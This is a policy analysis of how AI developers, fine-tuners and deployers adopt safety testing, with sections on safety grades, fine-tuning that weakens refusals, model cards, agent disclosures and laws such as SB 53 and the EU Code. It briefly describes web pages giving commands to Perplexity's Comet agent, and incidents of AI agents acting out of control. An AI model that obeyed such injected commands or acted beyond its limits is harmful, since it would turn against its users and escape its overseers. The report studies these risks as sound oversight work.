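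Because the overall score averages the domain grades, the four indicators on safety frameworks together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing. Each reviewer decides which indicators matter most within a domain, so two reviewers could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but the totals show that reviewers sometimes disagreed. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D− in the sixth. Its overall score was 0.33, but it could hardly have exceeded 0.17 if every F had been unanimous, so at least one reviewer must have given it a higher grade in at least one of those five domains.

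The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate. In a summary of the index, it states its aim of "creating reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could test its models carefully without doing either. But both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, so they don't affect the two grades in the table.

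SaferAI's scores and the institute's framework grades broadly agree on the five companies that both cover. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for that domain and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

### Tests that companies carry out

The three leaders earned their C+ for risk assessment with documented tests. They test versions of their models that don't refuse requests, give models tools to draw out more ability, work with outside testers and pay people who report flaws. Meta has expanded its testing but did not test for manipulation. xAI published no results on whether its model could automate AI research, and the reviewers thought it made a weak effort to draw out the model's full ability. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at the other four companies.

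The leaders' testing also has large gaps. None of the nine companies ran a trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, which is unsurprising given what such trials cost. Almost none had an independent expert check its evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after it had been in broad use inside the company.

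A company that got an F for risk assessment may still have run tests. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer its survey. Z.ai did answer and still got an F, but that was before it delayed GLM-5.3, so it might do slightly better now.

In its background notes for reviewers, the institute says that China relies more on law and government standards than on voluntary promises, which may partly account for the missing policies. But it adds that no binding Chinese rule or national standard explicitly addressed the severe risks these evaluations cover, so Chinese law wouldn't have required Alibaba or DeepSeek to run them.

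### Results that decide releases

Companies more often say that a bad result could stop them than show that it could. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 review include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues found that many of these passages leave the company wide discretion and don't make clear who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. Several of the leading companies have also weakened their pledges to pause.

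Companies may also break their own rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog, keeps a public dashboard of changes to company policies and violations of them. Drawing on that dashboard, its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* found that companies tended not to keep commitments that conflicted with releasing a model. It cites OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as an example of evading the rules. Because the dashboard tracks policy changes and violations, it can't show how often companies comply.

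The best evidence on the other side is more recent. In September, OpenAI, one of the richest developers, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence. When adopting a practice means letting test results change releases, the capacity view and the incentive view are hard to separate, because a small company that cancels a model loses a larger share of its business and also has fewer people to fix the fault.

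### Four comparisons of size and adoption

xAI is the hardest case for the capacity view. It has raised billions of dollars and, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, now goes by the name SpaceXAI. In February 2025 it published a draft policy with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The model's scores on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August xAI published the final policy, which no longer contained them.

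Stelling and colleagues describe these events but don't establish why xAI removed the thresholds. A shortage of specialist staff could explain a missing model card, but deleting a threshold that a model has just passed doesn't require specialists. METR's December review still lists xAI as having capability thresholds because xAI's policy contains other numerical limits, so counting the elements in each policy would not reveal the change.

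Alibaba and Z.ai work under the same national rules, but Alibaba is far larger. The institute's reviewers nevertheless gave them the same grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks, and their overall scores differ by 0.01. If money were the main obstacle, Alibaba should have scored much higher. The reviewers also credited both companies for having dedicated safety teams, so neither lacked specialists altogether.

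Neither view fully explains Mistral. It promised a policy in 2024 and had published none two years later, although it is much bigger than Magic. Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses, did publish one. The reviewers noted that Mistral's leaders consistently played down, and sometimes dismissed, the risks of frontier AI. If those leaders are sincere, Mistral's reason is closer to the proportionality view, since they would see little point in preparing for dangers they don't believe in. Being based in the EU had not led to a better result by June 2026, but the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August.

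Magic is the kind of small early adopter that the incentive view predicts, but it is weak evidence for that view because writing a policy took few resources, and Magic hasn't yet had to pay for the evaluations or hold back a product because of them. If it releases its new model with the promised tests, it will show that a very small team can carry out the practices it commits to. If it releases the model without them, either the capacity view or the incentive view could explain why.

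Size therefore seems to affect whether a developer publishes a policy more than what it does afterwards. Companies that can all afford serious testing differ from each other as much as rich companies differ from poor ones. Anthropic and OpenAI score about twice as high as xAI on their written policies, and well over twice as high on the two domains in the institute's index. Money can't explain that gap, and competition alone can't either, because all three compete for the same customers. The beliefs of a company's leaders probably matter a good deal, so adoption may not last if the leaders or their beliefs change.

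### Developers that nobody grades

The institute and SaferAI together cover sixteen developers. The institute chose its nine mainly from the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a policy. Neither assessment therefore covers a capable developer that has no policy and ranks lower on the leaderboard.

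Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, is the most important omission. The institute did not grade it, but did grade the makers of two models that scored lower on 400 competition mathematics problems Magic used to compare models. Kimi K3 solved 75% of the problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro 65% and GLM-5.3 45%. MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments, but METR and SaferAI record only that they have no policy. Tencent is also missing from both.

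Some ungraded developers may do better than graded ones. Based on its tests of Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab would probably get a higher mark for risk assessment than the four companies that got an F.

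## How far the practices reach fine-tuners and deployers

Thinking Machines tested the version of Inkling it released. A clinic that retrains the model on its own material, or a shop that connects it to a payment system, is using something different. If the first developer's safety work still protects people after such changes, a few well-tested models could make thousands of products safer, and it would matter little that fine-tuners and deployers do few tests themselves. Otherwise, each of them needs at least some tests of its own.

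Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue for the second position in *SafeTune*. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals after its maker has tested it, so the fine-tuner is usually best placed to measure the change. They have built a toolkit for measuring it, which gives them a stake in the answer, but the measurements mostly support them on refusals.

### What fine-tuners publish

Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). In its August 2026 report, it counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Alibaba puts the number at more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). The Hugging Face report also gives a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, according to Constellation Research. Some derivatives are only compressed copies that nobody has retrained.

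*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 7% of downloads on the platform go to models at least two steps removed from the original. Someone who downloads one of these models depends on the care of at least two fine-tuners as well as the original developer.

The main public evidence of that care is the model card, and many models don't have one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a card for 67% of models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. Several groups have looked at what the cards say about safety:

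| Models | What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Safety-specific fields in the card | 75% |
| 100 varied models with cards | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B | Safety-related aims or measures in the card | 10% |
| 2,688 derivatives of four small models | Safety-related aims or measures in the card | 5% |

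The first row comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, and the second from *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). Both found that the safety content was often thin. Many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test or a failure. Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity was almost unrelated to how well its card covered safety. Who developed the model mattered much more, so user demand doesn't seem to be pushing fine-tuners or anyone else to document safety.

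The last two rows are the most relevant to fine-tuners. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected derivatives of four models with one to two billion parameters, kept the model cards that contained certain keywords, and had a language model judge what each card documented. Of the 2,688 derivatives, 1,060 had a card that explained the training method, but only 147 had one that mentioned safety-related aims or measures, and 65 had one that covered the task, method, training data and safety.

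Even 5% is probably too high an estimate of safety testing, because a card could count if it described an intention but no test, or if it announced that the fine-tuner had removed the model's refusals. But some fine-tuners may test a model and not write about it, particularly if they made it for private use. The judge was also a small model that will have misread some cards. Fine-tuners rarely report safety work, but these figures don't measure how often they do it.

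### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 gave more harmful answers after further training on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Both models are now obsolete, so the finding would matter less if it applied only to them.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model and a Mistral model on two general question-and-answer collections, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing any questions about safety. They gave each version 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, in 44 categories from terrorism to unqualified financial advice. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of these requests that the model fulfilled, for all four combinations of model and data.

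The size of the increase depended partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%. A fine-tuner who tests one version and publishes another trained the same way could therefore misjudge its rate of harmful responses by nine percentage points.

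Fraser and colleagues also tried training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less damage, and one such dataset even improved safety at first. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from new content rather than retraining itself. This is a problem for fine-tuners, who usually retrain a model to give it new content.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the subject is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially reduced safety in a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than training on harmful material did.

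These are laboratory experiments, and results for published models are more mixed. Han and Takahashi used five sets of harmful requests to test seven public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, along with the version from before Meta's safety training. On average, these eight models scored 4.9 points out of 100 lower on safety than the original, or 3.1 points lower without the earlier Meta version, which isn't really a fine-tune. Six of the seven fine-tunes scored lower than the original and one scored higher.

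Four fine-tunes of a small Qwen model showed no drop in safety on average. Their main problem was that they refused more harmless requests than the original did.

The test conditions may have made the public models look safer than they are in use. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which a real deployer might leave out. Both sets of models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger published fine-tunes that businesses are more likely to use could behave differently.

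The cards were a poor guide to the results. The fine-tune with the largest fall, 14.2 points, had used a content-safety dataset that was mentioned on its card, while the one that improved, by 6.2 points, had no safety note. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why a buyer should prefer test results to a card's statements about safety.

A single test result can also mislead. Seth and colleagues point out that a refusal rate doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from indiscriminate ones, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. They also measure how often models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. Fine-tuners would find it most useful to compare the original and new models on both harmful requests and these harmless ones.

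The first developer's work on refusals therefore gives partial and unpredictable protection. Most of the public fine-tunes kept much of the original model's caution, but nobody could have predicted from the training recipe or the model card which ones would lose it.

### What developers who build on other people's models say they do

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked people who build software on pre-trained models how they handle safety. They interviewed 16 developers, most of them found through Hugging Face, and surveyed another 86 through the research platform Prolific. Some respondents were fine-tuners, some were deployers and many were both.

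Only 16% of those surveyed gave a low priority to testing for bad model behaviour, such as harmful or unreliable answers, and 27% gave a low priority to testing against misuse. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described some kind of safety test.

The interviews suggest that "testing" covers a wide range of effort. One developer picked a few questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Others combined automatic scoring with human review of doubtful cases, or asked specialists to help write the tests. A survey that asks only whether people test will count these as the same practice. Gao and colleagues didn't report separate figures for red-teaming or for a formal risk assessment before launch.

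Developers took the least care when they chose a model. Only five interviewees described studying a model's documentation or published results for safety problems, and three described working out which subjects would be sensitive for their users. Eight, half of the interviewees, relied on the companies that supplied their models or tools to have followed safety practices that would protect them, but few interviewees had checked what those companies had done.

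The problems they named help to explain this. In the survey, 84% agreed that poor documentation made safety harder and 83% said the same about a shortage of staff, the two problems with the joint highest average scores. One interviewee's company had no safety specialist, and another's was too small to have much of a budget. The capacity view fits the shortages of staff and money well, but documentation is a different kind of obstacle, because more money or staff won't get a deployer test records that its supplier never published. Developers also did little to help the next people in the chain, since writing documentation was one of the practices they followed least often.

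Gao and colleagues compared these answers with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Half of the incidents involved unreliable models, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, which the survey respondents had rated the least important of eight concerns. The incidents came from other companies' products, so the comparison can't show that the respondents' own tests failed. It does suggest that developers who test the model may also need to watch how people use the product.

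The study is early evidence from a small group of volunteers. Some respondents worked with image models, and only 9% of all respondents described a system whose failure could kill someone or cause serious damage. People also tend to describe their own habits generously. The survey is not enough to show that most deployers test adequately.

### What the makers of AI agents publish

Public records are less encouraging. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used AI agents, products that can carry out tasks such as browsing websites or updating customer records with little supervision. The researchers collected public information up to the end of 2025 and gave the companies four weeks to correct it. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23.

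Only four agents in the index had a safety report about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Most agents in the index run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and no company that built on another company's model had published such a report. Staufer, who led the work, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

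Safety tests of a model can miss faults in an agent built on it. In 2025, security researchers found that attackers could use web pages to give commands to Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity. The danger came from combining a model that reads untrusted text with software that lets it act on a user's accounts. Perplexity had published research on reducing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet.

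Responsibility for safety is harder to assign when a company sells tools for building agents. HubSpot, which makes marketing software, lets customers build their own agents from templates. It can't foresee every use, while its customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot said an outside firm had tested its security, but it didn't publish the methods or results. Other platforms, including Zapier and Salesforce, offer optional safeguards, so a customer that doesn't turn them on may have few protections.

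An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself must also handle access controls, logging and red-teaming (eWeek, *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, 2026).

The index records what companies publish, so it may miss private tests. Those tests could explain why the index differs from Gao and colleagues' survey, in which most developers said they tested. But a hospital choosing between two agents can't use results that neither supplier will show it. The index is also nearly a year old, and it covers general-purpose agents from prominent companies, so smaller, specialised products may do better or worse.

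### A medical adviser built on an open-weight model

Suppose a firm with twelve employees wants to sell an app that answers patients' questions. It takes an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, trains it on 20,000 questions and answers that doctors have reviewed, and runs the result on rented servers. The model's maker has published a full set of safety tests, and the firm has to decide which of them it can still rely on.

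| Maker's test | Does the result still hold? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Mostly, if the maker also tested copies trained for misuse | Keep laboratory and pathogen material out of the training data |
| Refusal of harmful requests | No | Repeat the test on the original and the new model |
| Refusal of harmless requests | No | Repeat it with questions that patients really ask |
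| General knowledge and reasoning | No | Have clinicians grade medical answers |
| Leaks of private training data | Only for the maker's own data | Try to extract the firm's data |
| Filters on the maker's hosted service | No, because the filters don't come with the weights | Test the firm's own filters and app |

The maker's work helps most with the first row. If the maker tested deliberately misused copies of its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a small firm that trains the same model on questions about rashes and blood pressure is very unlikely to make it more dangerous than those copies by accident. The firm therefore doesn't need to run a bioweapons evaluation. If the maker never tested a misused copy, the firm has no result to rely on and would do better to choose another model than to attempt the test itself.

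The refusal tests don't carry over, for the reasons already given. The firm also has to worry about its model refusing too much, since patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses, sexual health and illegal drugs. Fine-tuning can also reduce general ability. All seven public Llama fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested scored 2 to 12 points lower than the original on general knowledge and reasoning.

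A reasonable minimum would be five checks:

1. *Choose the model for its evidence.* Confirm exactly which version the firm has downloaded, and read what its maker tested and left out.
2. *Compare refusals before and after training.* Give both versions the same few hundred harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones that sound alarming. Leave out general tests that expect a model to refuse all medical advice, and use a medical set such as MedSafetyBench instead.
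3. *Have clinicians grade realistic answers.* Two of them should separately mark about 300 answers, with extra weight on emergencies, drug doses, pregnancy and children.
4. *Attack the finished app.* Testers should hold long conversations, pretend to be doctors and try to obtain other people's data.
5. *Start with a small pilot.* Keep records, make it easy for patients to report bad answers, and name someone who can switch the app off.

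The second check is cheap. Running 440 harmful and 440 harmless requests five times on both versions would produce 8,800 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 8.8 million tokens, or about $4 at the price AISI paid for GLM-5.2. A model this small should cost less.

Most of the expense is in the third. If each answer takes five minutes to mark, 300 answers would take each clinician 25 hours. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. When testers find no dangerous answers in *n* independent tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence:

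*3 ÷ 300 = 1%*

Even after a test that found no dangerous answers, the app could still give up to about 100 a month if it answers 10,000 similar questions in that time. That is a strong reason to run the pilot and to have a rule that sends anyone with signs of an emergency to a person.

The firm should decide before it starts which results would stop the launch. It should test the exact version it intends to release and repeat the second and third checks whenever it retrains the model, because Fraser and colleagues found that the same recipe can produce noticeably different models. The firm still needs any approval a medical regulator requires.

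These checks would take a few weeks, mostly from people a medical company needs anyway. Under the capacity view, the firm is therefore excused from only the first row of the table. The proportionality view leads to much the same conclusion, because the main danger here is bad advice to patients, and only the firm can test for it.

### How to find out who tests

No one knows what share of fine-tuners test a model for safety before publishing it. Counts of model cards measure what fine-tuners report, and experiments on a few fine-tunes measure the effects of training, so neither gives that share. The evidence on deployers is a little better, but it covers only 86 volunteers and 30 prominent agents, so it can't be used to estimate an adoption rate for businesses in general.

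A random sample of derived models would be a practical start. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It checked whether 80 randomly chosen public adapters, small files that modify an existing model, would work with the model the researchers had specified. Only six did, mostly because the others had been made for a different model. The audit concerned compatibility, not safety, but it also found that the adapters used elsewhere in the paper were far from typical. Hand-picked fine-tuned models could mislead people about safety in the same way.

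A safety survey would first need to remove compressed copies and abandoned experiments. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, which is a sensible minimum. The researchers could then sample popular and obscure models separately, because the two groups answer different questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of models are popular and receive 90% of downloads, and that fine-tuners tested 60% of the popular models and 5% of the rest:

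- Share of models tested: *0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.1%*
- Share of downloads that go to tested models: *0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 5% = 54.5%*

Both figures are valid, but the first describes how fine-tuners behave, and the second is closer to how well users are protected. A random sample of 400 models from each group would estimate that group's rate to within about five percentage points.

Getting answers would be harder than drawing the sample. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users, and only 17 arranged an interview. Fine-tuners who reply to a survey about safety are probably also more careful than those who don't. The researchers should therefore also run their own short refusal test on a random subset of the fine-tuned models and the original models, which requires no cooperation from the fine-tuners.

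Deployers have no equivalent public list, so a national statistics office could add a few questions to an existing business survey. It should ask about the company's most recent AI product, since inventing a particular test is harder than exaggerating usual practice. It could ask whether the company obtained the supplier's test results and tested the product in its own setting, whether anyone tried to make the product misbehave, and whether the findings changed or delayed the launch. The office could also ask a small random sample of respondents to show a dated test report, which would give some idea of how far to trust the rest.

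## Whether law and outside pressure speed adoption

A survey could show how many fine-tuners and deployers test their models, but not what would persuade the rest to start. If companies hold back because they have too little incentive, laws and outside pressure should speed adoption by changing what a company gains or loses by acting. Companies that ignored Anthropic's example for years should then act once they face a duty, a deadline or a demanding customer. If they lack the capacity instead, they are likely to respond late or produce documents backed by little actual safety work.

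Four interventions since 2024 provide a partial test of whether law and outside pressure speed adoption: the Seoul commitments, the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the White House accord of September 2026. The test is only partial because most of these rules applied to companies that were already doing what the rules required, so their compliance is not evidence that the rules changed their behavior.

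### A promise with a date

The Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to publish their safety policies before the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Three of the twenty eventual signatories had a policy at the time of the Seoul summit, and twelve had one by March 2025, so about half of the seventeen that lacked a policy wrote one within ten months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise these policies, dates xAI's first draft to the day of the deadline.

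Nobody faced a fine for missing the deadline. Nine days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep every part of the promise. No other signatory had published a policy by December 2025.

The deadline probably sped up publication. Nine companies published within months of each other, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which hadn't signed, published nothing. But companies that sign are likely to be more willing in the first place, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of signing. The commitments also worked only once, because after February 2025 the remaining signatories had no new date to meet and could see that missing the old one had few consequences.

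### Two laws for companies that already had policies

The EU and California can impose fines. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's Code had to comply from August 2025, though enforcement began only a year later. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. Meta must show that its own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information than a signatory would.

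All five companies already had policies, so the Code can only show whether law leads companies to adopt safety practices more fully. One of its more demanding rules is that qualified independent evaluators should test each new model unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one. In June 2026, ten months after signatories had to start complying, the Future of Life Institute found that almost none of the nine companies in its index had independent experts check their evaluations. No company could be fined yet, so repeating the assessment in 2027 would be more informative.

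SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. Shortly before that date, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and gave the law as its reason. xAI issued a new version of its policy on 30 December without explaining why. TensorFeed, an anonymous website, reports that OpenAI added a separate compliance document in May 2026.

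None of these companies was new to safety policies. The Seoul signatories that never published one, such as Mistral and MiniMax, probably fall below California's thresholds, as Z.ai does. The law therefore did little about the companies furthest behind.

The law also left companies able to retreat from their safety commitments. Anthropic wrote in December that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning such commitments. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, which was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and keeps it separate from its compliance document. Keeping two documents lets a company put its legal duties in one and remain free to rewrite the other.

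### Deadlines under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with President Trump. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Meta's chief executive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. The accord set no penalties or dates, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to.

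Under deadlines announced on 3 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise on oversight, that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

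It is too early to measure the accord's effect. Anthropic will be a poor test because it had already promised an outside check of its procedures about once a year. SpaceX will be a better one because it now owns xAI, which got an F for governance in the Future of Life Institute's index. If SpaceX gives an auditor real access and lets the findings reach its board, the accord will have achieved something that competitors' example and signing the EU Code apparently had not.

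| Intervention | Maximum penalty | Companies that already had a policy | Change so far | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None | 3 of 20 signatories | 12 of 20 by March 2025, then no more that year | Developers that chose to sign |
| EU Code, August 2025 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | All four signatories named above, and Meta | Fuller documents, little independent checking by June 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk, and a few fine-tuners |
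| SB 53, January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which all published new documents | Policies that companies must follow | Developers of the largest models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | All six signatories | Teams and auditors due by 31 December | Six large companies |

None of the four extends far down the supply chain from developers to users. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by an American think tank, notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under the EU Code, a signatory must tell deployers and users how to report serious incidents. A hospital would therefore know how to report an incident, but the Code doesn't require it to test its triage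 assistant.

### Longer policies with looser terms

A law that leads developers to write policies may not make those policies stronger. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Among the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Language models did much of the classification, and no second person classified the changes independently, though repeated runs gave a similar result.

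The 75% leaves out commitments that were entirely new. Adding them, and splitting the revisions at the date SB 53 took effect, changes the picture:

| Date of the revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened or new |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2026 | 113 | About 83 |
| After 1 January 2026 | 117 | 166 |
| After 1 January 2026, without Meta | 106 | 96 |

Companies went from a net loss of commitments to a net gain, but Meta accounts for the reversal. It added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, more than any other company. In the same revision, it replaced its rule for high-risk models, "Do not release", with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now release such a model if it has good evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The new rule is defensible, since safeguards do matter. But this change counts as only one weakening against 57 additions, and it may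 well matter more than most of them.

xAI's revision of June 2026 went the same way. Its previous policy contained a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. The new one instead promises to judge whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable, with a margin for safety. The terms closely resemble those of the EU Code, and the new version came out about a month before enforcement began. European law may thus have shaped the wording of xAI's policy while the company gave up a number that outsiders could have checked. The law isn't solely to blame for such changes, because Google DeepMind had removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds before SB 53 took effect.

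### The reasons companies gave

Companies rarely explain a policy change clearly enough for outsiders to identify its cause, but Microsoft did in February 2026. Its original policy provided for a discussion every six months of how to improve the policy. Microsoft changed this to at least every twelve months, and its list of changes described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a review at least once a year, so Microsoft used the legal minimum as a reason to hold these discussions less often.

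Anthropic's compliance document for SB 53 shows that a safety commitment can become vaguer, and so harder to break, even as the law makes it easier to enforce. Anthropic risks a fine under SB 53 if it doesn't follow the document, though it says much of the content came from practices it had followed for years. Some commitments on security audits were later moved into the document from Anthropic's voluntary policy. Zhu found that the earlier text had promised expert red-teamers with an established reputation, while the later text says only that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

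To explain why they had held back a model, OpenAI cited test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, and Z.ai cited the growth in GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. In these few cases, legal duties explain what companies wrote and when they reviewed it, but companies based their release decisions on what the models could do.

### China's binding rules

China has regulated AI services more directly than the United States, but mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Since August 2023, its generative AI rules have governed what services offered to the public may produce, and services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. These requirements give Chinese developers a stronger baseline than their Western competitors on some measures of accountability.

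The baseline doesn't cover severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no explicit legal duty to test for these risks when they got an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index. These companies clearly have staff who can run a required assessment and deal with a regulator. They do this for content, where the law requires it, but not for biological weapons, which is decent evidence for the incentive view. It isn't conclusive, because testing a model for forbidden political content takes less scientific expertise than testing it for help with a pathogen.

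China's rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to someone in another country who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately.

Two of the most notable changes at Chinese companies went beyond these rules. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, published a safety policy, though it may no longer be in force. Both companies may have wanted to prepare for future regulation or reassure foreign customers. They may also have become worried about their own models, as Z.ai said it was.

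### Buyers, insurers, investors and public grades

SB 53 places no duty on organisations that only buy AI products, but according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, its disclosures give buyers a standard for judging suppliers that didn't exist before 2026. A bank choosing a frontier lab's model can read the lab's policy and its report on that model, and refuse to sign until the lab explains a missing test. If the bank chose GLM-5.2 instead, it would get no such documents under California law, so buyers can put the most pressure on the companies that already do the most on safety.

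Insurers could put pressure on deployers that the laws don't cover. Cyber insurers commonly ask whether customers use basic protections such as two-step login. An insurer could ask a clinic for a dated test report before covering its medical chatbot, and charge more if it had none. This should work best for frequent, modest losses, because insurers can learn from past claims. A pandemic that began with help from an AI model would be very hard to price and too large for most insurers to cover.

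An investor in several AI companies has a reason to want all of them to test their models, even when each company would do better by skipping the tests. In the earlier example, developers A and B each did better by releasing an untested model, whatever the other did. But someone who owned both companies outright would lose 20 if both delayed release to test, 26 if only one did and 32 if neither did. Customers moving from one company to the other would make no difference to that owner, and an accident at either would hurt both investments. A fund that owned only part of each company would have the same reason to want testing, but a weaker one.

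These are arguments about what insurers and investors could do. It is hard to find a public case in which either made a developer run an evaluation, publish a policy or delay a release, so neither insurance nor investor pressure can yet count as evidence for the incentive view.

Public grading has a longer record but shows no clear pattern. Of the three companies The Midas Project named in February 2025, Meta has since published a much longer policy, xAI finalised its draft but removed thresholds that its own model had passed, and Mistral still had no policy in mid-2026. Grades may affect how companies present their policies more than what the policies contain. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The difference almost disappears if a vague reference to the subject counts as disclosure,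 and Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Still, a grader who relied on companies' own summaries would get too favourable an impression.

### Deadlines, incidents and new abilities in one year

A change that followed a law may still have had another cause. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and EU enforcement began in August. CSIS reports that concern about Mythos led the White House to consider reviewing powerful models before release, though its June order made such reviews voluntary. Around the same time, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. The companies were responding to the same new AI abilities as the government.

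The accord has the same problem. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the accord followed several incidents in which AI agents had acted out of control. It also came a day after OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If all six companies have auditors in January, the incidents may be as much the reason as the accord.

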